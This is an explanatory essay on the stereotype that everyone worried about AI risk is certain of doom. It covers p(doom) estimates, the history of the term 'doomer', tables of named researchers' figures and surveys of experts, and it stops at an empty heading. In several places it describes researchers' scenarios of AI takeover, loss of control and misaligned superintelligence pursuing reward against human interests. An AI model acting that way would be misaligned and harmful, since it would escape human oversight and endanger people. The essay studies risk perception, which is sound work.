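# The portrayal of everyone concerned about AI risk as certain of doom

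## What "doomer" and "p(doom)" mean

An "AI doomer" is, loosely, someone who worries that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or do it comparably permanent harm. The word is often an insult, and many people who use it assume that doomers are certain of the outcome. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained of a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", in remarks quoted in Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'*. He was more specific in July, when he dismissed "the fact that this is going to be the end of humanity" as "complete nonsense" in the interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

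Two months later Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote on X, in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest at the leading AI companies' conduct. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as "low" and saw the danger in future systems that can improve themselves. If his estimate is close to 10%, he thinks humanity is far more likely than not to survive the decade, but he also thinks the danger is serious enough to warn about in public, against his employer's commercial interest.

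The doomer stereotype combines two claims about "the concerned", meaning people who publicly hold that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify action now, whatever probability they give it. The first claim is that they all think alike, and the second is that they are certain of doom, or nearly so. Evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other. If every concerned researcher gave a probability of exactly 10%, they would all think alike, but none would be certain. If half gave 99% and half gave 5%, many would be nearly certain, but the group would not share a view. Testing both claims therefore requires looking at how much people's estimates vary as well as how high they are. A reasonable cut-off for near-certainty is 90%, though the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

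### The basic terms

"P(doom)" is short for "probability of doom". AISafety.info, a site where specialists and volunteers explain AI risk, defines it in *What is "p(doom)"?* as how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe is. The probability is subjective: a person who gives 20% is reporting a degree of belief, usually without a formal model that produces the number. AISafety.info compares this with giving one team a 20% chance of winning a match, which a person can do even if the two teams have never met. That person should consider a $1 bet on the team at 4-to-1 odds fair, because winning $4 one time in five offsets losing $1 the other four times. The estimates are imprecise and can change with what a person has lately been thinking about. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild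 guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

p(doom) is the probability that a catastrophe happens, whether or not anyone could have stopped it, although the word "doom" suggests fate. Even someone whose p(doom) is 95% can consistently believe that the right decisions would prevent the disaster, but expect people to make the wrong ones.

Two people with the same p(doom) may have different events in mind. Some people count only human extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not anyone survives. A takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, and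 extinction could happen without a takeover, for instance if a person used AI to design a biological weapon.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a warning about superintelligence in September 2026, the week he joined the company's board. He wrote that if people build it "without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to "permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. It is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions of AGI vary. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

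Christiano gave no odds that anyone will build superintelligence in this careless way. If someone does, he expects a loss of control, and if that happens, he thinks most people could die. A listener who remembers only "a board member of OpenAI says AI will kill most people" has dropped both conditions and mistaken a possibility for a forecast.

### Where the words came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and probability. Tim Tyler, a programmer and sceptic, wondered "why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suggested attention-seeking and good marketing as reasons. Tyler's examples, which were not about AI in particular, included the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn notice with a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*, and the scientists who had kept their symbolic Doomsday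 Clock at about five minutes to midnight for half a century.

For years afterward, LessWrong readers and AI researchers used the term as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks. It reached an even larger audience in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Axios described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction.

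People used the word "doomer" before anyone applied it to AI. By 2008 it was in use on internet forums about peak oil, whose members expected oil to run short and society to collapse as a result. One self-described doomer, the Canadian Paul Chefurka, ran a website advising readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children. Not all of them despaired. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers, told them to "adopt a positive attitude". In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew "Doomer" as a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". The name played on "boomer", already a term of mockery. A 2019 *New Yorker* essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who argued that the world would not avert climate catastrophe, brought the word to general readers. By 2020 there were self-described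 "climate doomers", some of whom drew on a paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, who saw no chance of averting a near-term breakdown of civilization.

The word already suggested someone who knows the end is coming and has often given up. Writers were applying it to AI by the spring of 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A week later *TIME* ran an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* treated both as stages in the rise of "AI Doomerism", although a six-month pause and an airstrike are very different requests. In December 2023 Robison (2023), reporting for Fortune, described a whole Silicon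 Valley camp as "often dubbed 'doomers'". Its opponents were the effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development.

### What people mean by an "AI doomer"

The label covers at least three beliefs about extinction:

- AI could plausibly cause it, and the chance is high enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts believe this, as do several heads of AI companies. An estimate of 10% is ample for it, and 2% might do.
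- AI will probably cause it, and people should try to prevent it anyway. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are the best-known examples.
- AI will inevitably cause it, so there is no point in trying. This fatalism is close to what "doomer" means in arguments about the climate, but it is uncommon among people who worry about AI.

Looser uses of "doomer" add to the confusion. Huang's complaint in January was largely about predictions of mass unemployment, which people can make without expecting AI to kill anyone. Others use the word for pessimists about technology in general, which is a poor description of many people who worry about AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but said that if it does not, things will go "really, really great".

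Even journalists who define "doomer" with some care disagree about whom it covers. TechTarget reserves "AI doomerism" for "a particularly extreme subset" of those concerned about existential risk, and gives Yudkowsky as its example. A feature for MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, describes doomers as a community who believe that AI "could get so good it could be bad". Its interviewees included Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. With his estimate of 10% to 20%, Hinton easily fits the feature's definition but probably not TechTarget's.

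People who work on AI safety also use "doomer" inconsistently. Some reserve it for people whose p(doom) is above 80%, and others apply it to anyone who takes the danger seriously. Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, has proposed replacing it with terms for different ranges of p(doom): "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" from about 20% to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. Bensinger also suggested separate names for views on whether and when to build AGI, since people with the same estimate can favor different policies. None of these terms has caught on.

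### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is the best-known expression of the belief that extinction is plausible enough to act on. Its signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing the danger of AI-caused extinction should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axios' *AI's doom or boom* (2024) lists Hinton, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

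The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Agreeing with its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war doesn't require certainty either, since governments spend heavily against both without believing that either is bound to end humanity. People with very different estimates could therefore sign it, and a signature shows that a person takes extinction seriously but is no evidence that they expect it. Amodei signed with an estimate of around 10% to 25%, while Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was above 80% by that December.

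### From "could" to "will"

A writer can establish that someone is a doomer in the mild sense and then argue as though the person had made a confident prediction. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial published that September, does this to Coxon. Coxon had written, in a post reported by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The editorial opens with a misquotation, "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", and sets it beside lines attributed to Greta Thunberg, on what climate change "will" do, and to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, on how many people "will be starving". It quotes Coxon's own sentence, with its "could", only after that, and introduces it as a "grim prediction". It argues that because Ehrlich's famine never came, there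 is little reason to believe Coxon. It also counts President Jimmy Carter among the failed prophets, although his 1977 warning that "we could use up" the world's proven oil reserves within about a decade was also a statement of possibility.

If a catastrophe doesn't happen, that refutes a prediction that it would happen by then, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim that it could. Suppose a person puts the risk at 10% over ten years, spread evenly. That is about 1% a year, so a year without catastrophe barely counts against their estimate. Someone who puts it at 95% over the same period is committed to about 26% a year, so each such year is modest evidence against theirs. If the risk arrives only with more capable systems, as Hubinger thinks, the early years provide even less evidence. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, passed over this difference in August 2025 when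 he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Part of his case, as Fortune (2025) reported it, was that uncontrollable superintelligence had not come to pass. This counts against anyone who had forecast it by then, but is nearly irrelevant to someone who gave it a 10% chance by 2035.

Writers can portray concern as certainty without being hostile. In the 2024 column that reported Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, Axios introduced the investor Marc Andreessen as arguing for a coming techno-utopia "with equal certainty" to the doomers. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, in Futurism, reported that "some researchers" had stopped saving because they assumed AI had "guaranteed the downfall of humanity", but its headline called them "AI experts" without the "some". An essay on the AI apocalypse for Just Tech, a Social Science Research Council platform, recast the warnings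 as prophecy. Treating them this way, rather than as estimates of, say, a 10% risk, made it easier to conclude, as the essay did, that they were more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than as a matter for policy.

Some people concerned about AI risk do present doom as certain. Protesters from the activist group Stop AI have carried posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares that slogan with Hubinger's figure and one from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw "maybe 20%" odds that AI misalignment would upend ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg, who takes no position on whether the warnings are true, complains that Shlegeris obscured the threat with dry qualifiers and credits Stop AI with at least making the point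 clearly. But the slogan makes a different claim, because it presents extinction as certain, while Shlegeris's estimate leaves about an 80% chance that misalignment would not upend ordinary life in that year.

People misread p(doom) partly because 10% is low for a forecast but very high for a risk. As Axios observed, a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Listeners who are alarmed by Hubinger's figure have understood it, but they are mistaken if they later remember the alarm and conclude that Hubinger must have been sure of doom.

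## Probabilities that named researchers have published

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is unremarkable among the p(doom) figures that well-known people have published. Those figures run from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to over 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The table lists fifteen people's estimates, roughly from lowest to highest. The last column matters because few of these people were estimating the same thing.

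| Person | Estimate | Date | Event and time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity; no time span |
| William MacAskill, philosopher | 1–10% | undated | None recorded |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | October 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI this century |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | about 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction; no time span |
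| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | 4% and 15% | September 2026 | Loss of control within one year and within three |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | about 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic"; no time span |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no time span |
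| Scott Aaronson, theoretical computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | Depends on the definition of doom; no time span |
| Geoffrey Irving, computer scientist | about 50% | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI; no time span |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70–80% | April 2025 | None recorded |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | over 80% | December 2023 | "p(doom)", undefined |
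| Max Tegmark, physicist | over 90% | April 2025 | A race to AGI ends in loss of control of Earth; no time span |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | over 95% | undated | Human extinction, if people build superintelligence with roughly current methods |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | 2024 | AI wipes out humanity within 100 years |

Only four of the fifteen rows, those for Ord, Hubinger, Christiano and Yampolskiy, include a time span. The rows also describe different events. Amodei's 25% covers anything that goes very badly, Irving's 50% is for everyone dying, and Aaronson's range covers many scenarios in which people destroy themselves and AI plays some causal role. Bengio based his 20% partly on guesses of a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or its users would turn the technology against humanity on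 a large scale. Multiplying those gives a little over 25%, so he presumably allowed for other things as well.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute. In a post on X less than two weeks later, he gave 50% again, but this time as the chance if someone creates superintelligence. The two statements agree only if he thinks superintelligence is close to inevitable.

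Yudkowsky's estimate is also conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay he co-wrote, calls extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods. People sometimes exaggerate his confidence. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, corrects Hinton for saying in a video that Yudkowsky is "99.999" percent sure, and calls that "an insane degree of confidence".

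In March 2024 Yampolskiy put the probability of doom at 99.999999%, which leaves one chance in 100 million of avoiding it. Three months later he put it at 99.9%, which leaves one in a thousand. Yudkowsky's figure leaves up to one in 20. All three figures mean doom is nearly certain, but the chances of avoiding it differ widely, and probably no one can tell 99.9% from 99.999999% by introspection.

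### Counting the near-certain

A volunteer-edited online list of p(doom) estimates had 39 entries in early December 2026, enough for a rough count. Because many entries are ranges, a person counts here as near-certain only if their whole range is at 90% or above, and as expecting doom only if their whole range is above 50%. Figures like "over 80%" are classed by their stated minimum. Hinton is counted at 10–20%, the estimate he gives after allowing for other people's opinions, although his independent impression is above 50%.

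| Where the estimate lies | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly below 1% | 4 | Marc Andreessen, Grady Booch, Yann LeCun, the developer known as 15 |
| Below 50%, but not wholly below 1% | 14 | Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Vitalik Buterin, Destiny, Lex Fridman, Geoffrey Hinton, Lina Khan, William MacAskill, Benjamin Mann, Elon Musk, Casey Newton, Toby Ord, Kevin Roose, Nate Silver |
| A minimum of 10% or less, with no maximum | 3 | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Evan Hubinger |
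| At 50%, or a range that includes it | 8 | Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Holden Karnofsky, Shane Legg, Jan Leike, Emad Mostaque, Emmett Shear |
| Above 50%, with a minimum below 90% | 6 | Andrew Critch, David Duvenaud, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Kokotajlo, David Krueger, Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Wholly at 90% or above | 4 | Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark, Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

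Four of the 39 people (10%) are near-certain of doom, and ten (26%) expect it. These shares slightly understate how well the stereotype fits people who are concerned about AI risk, because the list includes people who dismiss the risk. Without the four who put it below 1%, the shares rise to four in 35 (11%) and ten in 35 (29%).

High estimates are common among people concerned about AI risk, but near-certainty is not, even in a stricter count that includes only the 24 people whose whole range is at 10% or above. Of these, 17% are near-certain of doom and 42% expect it. Adding Hendrycks, Karnofsky and Leike, whose answers allow for 90% but don't commit them to it, raises the near-certain share to seven in 24, or 29%. That is about the highest share the list supports, unless one assumes that Hubinger's "more than 10%" means more than 90%.

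Activists are not necessarily near-certain of doom either. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, has a p(doom) of 40%. According to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'".

### Problems with the list

People appear on the list because they are well known and someone recorded their estimate, so it is not a representative sample of AI researchers or of people concerned about AI risk. It omits most researchers and includes a podcaster, a live streamer and two technology journalists. Four of the estimates come from a single interview show, Doom Debates, whose guests are probably more interested in the question than most people. Those estimates are 85%, 85%, 12% and 5%, so it isn't obvious whether including them skews the list up or down.

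The entries also cover fifteen years, and some of them record loose remarks as if they were estimates:

- **Shane Legg**, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is down for 5–50% with a date of May 2025, but the words come from a 2011 interview. The question was about the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. As the If Anyone Builds It site quotes him, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. This is closer to declining to answer than to giving a range.
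- **Holden Karnofsky**, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is down for 10–90%. In 2022 he was discussing what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The entry therefore records which confident views he rejects, and near-certainty of doom is one of them.
- **Jan Leike**, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has the same range for a different reason. An interviewer offered "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as a personal guess, and Leike said he would probably give that range too.
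- **Paul Christiano** is still at 50%, on the strength of a 2023 post in which he gave a much lower figure for most people dying.

Without Legg, Karnofsky and Leike, four of the remaining 32 people would be near-certain, or 12.5%, so these errors hardly affect the main result. A more serious problem is that people answered different questions. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, once gave "like 20 percent" as the chance that she would personally die from AI before 2100, which differs from the chance of extinction.

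*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a Simon Fraser University chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts people by their reasoning rather than their numbers alone. Its four groups range from those who think external controls on AI are sufficient to those who think alignment is unsolvable. Only the last group is labelled "near-certain", and even with this grouping, the chart warns against comparing the figures directly.

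### Scott Alexander's list, then and now

In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander published a shorter list in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. He complained that online debates usually set someone who thinks the risk of extinction is zero against someone who thinks it is any other number. Among concerned people, he wrote, the numbers were "all over the place". He named six people, whose estimates ranged from 2% for Aaronson to what seemed to be above 90% for Yudkowsky. Alexander's own estimate was about 33%. He thought it very plausible that humanity would die, but more likely that it would survive, at least for a while.

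Alexander also warned that the list was skewed, making Yudkowsky look like the only person above 50%. He said there were others, but he had trouble thinking of ones who were famous enough for readers to recognize and had given a specific number in public. A list of famous people can therefore understate or overstate how many people concerned about AI risk have high estimates.

Later figures are available for most of the people he named:

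| Person | March 2023 | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | 5–50% (October 2026) |
| William MacAskill | 3% | 1–10% (undated) |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% | 15% within three years (September 2026) |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% | about 20% (by June 2026) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% | over 95% (undated) |

The list also included Karnofsky at 50%, on what Alexander called a somewhat related question, and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%. Aaronson's estimate has clearly gone up, though perhaps partly because he later used a broader definition of doom. MacAskill's 3% is within his later range, and Yudkowsky's figure has barely changed.

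Alexander lowered his own estimate, at least for extinction. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humans without being stopped will want to do so, given the effort companies currently put into safety. He would say 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a dictatorship with abhorrent values or an engineered pandemic. His p(doom) is therefore 20% if doom means extinction and 44% (20% + 80% × 30%) if it means any existential catastrophe. Both figures assume that no international pause happens first.

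Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance of a well-designed pause, which he says seems to imply lowering his p(doom) from 20% to perhaps 12%. He gives reasons for not lowering it, including that a pause may only delay the danger, but he also admits that he may be attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low". If other people have the same attachment, published estimates may be more moderate than private ones.

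### Christiano and Shlegeris in autumn 2026

Christiano gave three sets of figures in about ten weeks. He gave the first in September, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimating the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He offered these as a rough indication of how big he thinks the problem is.

He worried about such a short period because he believed AI might soon do all AI research by itself. Within six months of that point, he thought, there could be more algorithmic progress than in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected this to produce superintelligence, which companies would have trained to pursue reward and might not be able to control.

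In November, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped the true figure was lower because governments might slow things down. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die as a result of a takeover.

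Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die. That could be true even if most of them died of something else. Heart disease, for example, is the leading cause of death in many countries but accounts for well under half of deaths.

A week later, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) reports this as an estimate of about 10% in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That would be more than double the 4% Christiano gave in September.

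That probably overstates the change. If he was thinking in orders of magnitude, someone at 4% could say "more like 10%", because the halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3%. But he does seem to have become more worried. Constantin lists among his reasons the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

Shlegeris gave his "maybe 20%" in the week of the lectures, in response to a forecast by the AI Futures Project that, on the current path, AI will match the researchers at leading AI companies in 2027. His figure is higher than Christiano's for the same one-year period, but it also covers collateral damage, such as the disruption from a major war.

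Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, mixes up the two men's statements, attributing to Christiano the sentence containing the 20% figure and the phrase "dead or enslaved", which Wennerberg had quoted five days earlier as Shlegeris's. Wilkins also writes that a coin toss may be the best odds available for averting a takeover "over the next year or so". In Wells's account, the coin flip was for three years and applied only if development went as fast as possible.

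### Are estimates rising?

Someone who accepts these counts could still argue that the stereotype is coming true, because there is some evidence that estimates are rising. Hendrycks wrote in December 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Aaronson's has also risen since 2023. Christiano's change may be the strongest evidence. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but he now talks about coin-flip odds.

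Other estimates have stayed about the same or fallen. Alexander's fell from 33% to 20%, while Kokotajlo's was 70% in 2023 and 70–80% in 2025. Semafor reports that in September 2026, the week of Hubinger's post, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". That figure is the bottom of the range he gave in 2024. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes an earlier event at which he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%. He regards all such figures as guesses, so the difference may not mean much.

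The near-certain group also shows little sign of growing. The 39-entry list has five estimates from 2026: under 1%, 5%, over 10%, 5–50% and 50%. None is wholly above 50%. The dated near-certain estimates are all from 2024 and 2025. Five estimates is a very small sample, and the list does not yet include Christiano's recent statements, but if near-certainty were spreading quickly among prominent people, the 2026 estimates would probably include at least one example of it.

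Some of the apparent rise comes from people expecting the danger sooner, rather than thinking it more likely overall. Longterm Wiki gives Christiano's 2023 estimate of an eventual AI takeover as 22%. His September figure of 15% within three years is below that, so it is consistent with the same total risk arriving sooner. The coin-flip estimate is higher than 22%, but it assumes the fastest possible development.

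A one-year estimate can make people sound less pessimistic than they are. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down, so his relatively low figure for that year partly reflects doubt that superintelligence will arrive that soon. Small annual risks also add up. A 20% risk every year comes to about 89% over ten years. At 10% a year, the total takes about 22 years to reach 90%, and at 4% a year it takes about 56.

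These calculations assume that the annual risk stays constant, but neither man has said that it will. Christiano's September figures imply that it rises at first, from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two. The risk after that depends on whether the danger persists. Someone who expects a single dangerous transition, after which humanity has either lost control of AI or learned how to keep control, can put the risk at 20% for the coming year and still put the overall risk far below 90%.

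## What surveys of researchers and forecasters find

Survey respondents answer much the same question at about the same time, usually anonymously, whereas a list of well-known people's estimates mixes different questions, dates and occasions. The most direct way to test the stereotype is to survey people who are concerned about AI risk.

### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who lead work on existential risks, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

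Estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, so about three-quarters of respondents put the risk at 50% or lower. Nine people (15%) gave 70% or more. The organizers did not say how many gave 90% or more, but at least one person gave 95%, so between one and nine respondents (2% to 15%) were near-certain.

These figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and several respondents said the difference mattered to them. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another could not see how humans would keep control of something far more capable than themselves.

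The organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or less effort to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The answers are hard to square with a community convinced that misaligned AI is about to kill everyone:

- Takeovers by humans using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on them.
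- "Better futures" work, which tries to improve the long-run future if humanity survives, averaged +0.51.
- Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, so respondents leaned slightly toward spending less on it.

The last result came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned toward more effort. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, ranking it tenth of 14. They most often chose advocacy, policy, corporate advocacy and relations between the US and China. These choices may partly reflect how neglected each field is rather than how dangerous the problem it addresses is. A person can think misaligned AI is the largest threat and still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

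The attendees were not a random sample. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, which the critic guessed made up about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Others said that MIRI and the campaigners for a pause were among the groups outside that set. An attendee thought that about half of the outside groups were decently represented. If the most pessimistic people were the most likely to be missing, the survey understates how common near-certainty of doom is.

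In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centers. The first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave a median of 20% and a mean of about 30% for the first question, and a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% for the second.

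One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the median was 70% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who named a different employer. How pessimistic AI safety researchers look in a survey can therefore depend on how many of the respondents work at MIRI.

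In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics to try to work out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The medians of the three groups of concerned people ranged from 20% to 30%, although the questions differed and the organizers of each exercise chose whom to include.

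### Surveys of AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, and many would not count as concerned about AI risk. Both sides of the debate still cite them, one as evidence that concern is mainstream and the other as evidence that it is fringe.

The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for a reply. They received 2,778. Nearly everyone answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time span:

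| Cause and time span | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances; no time span | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances; within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI; no time span | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In a separate question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Only one in ten put 25% or more on extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, so the share who were nearly certain of such an outcome must be smaller still. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

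The median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

The survey is now three years old, a long time in AI. Its respondents expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but AI already does this. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024. In October 2025, she described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology.

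*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked researchers who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The low figure seems to show that researchers are barely concerned about existential risk, but the question asked only for their greatest worry.

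*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, contrasts the survey with headlines about "AI 'doomers'" and answers, "Our survey suggests not". That answer goes beyond what the survey question can show, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity could easily be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey seem to have felt this way. 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the 11 scenarios, even though many also gave extinction a 5% or 10% chance.

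The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted answers into categories. It counted alignment and control separately (4.0%), along with advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." The five categories add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Even by this broader count, most researchers were more worried about something else.

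O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty and the variety of their concerns. Open questions reveal more of that variety, but they can't measure how likely each researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is.

### What divides worried experts from unworried ones

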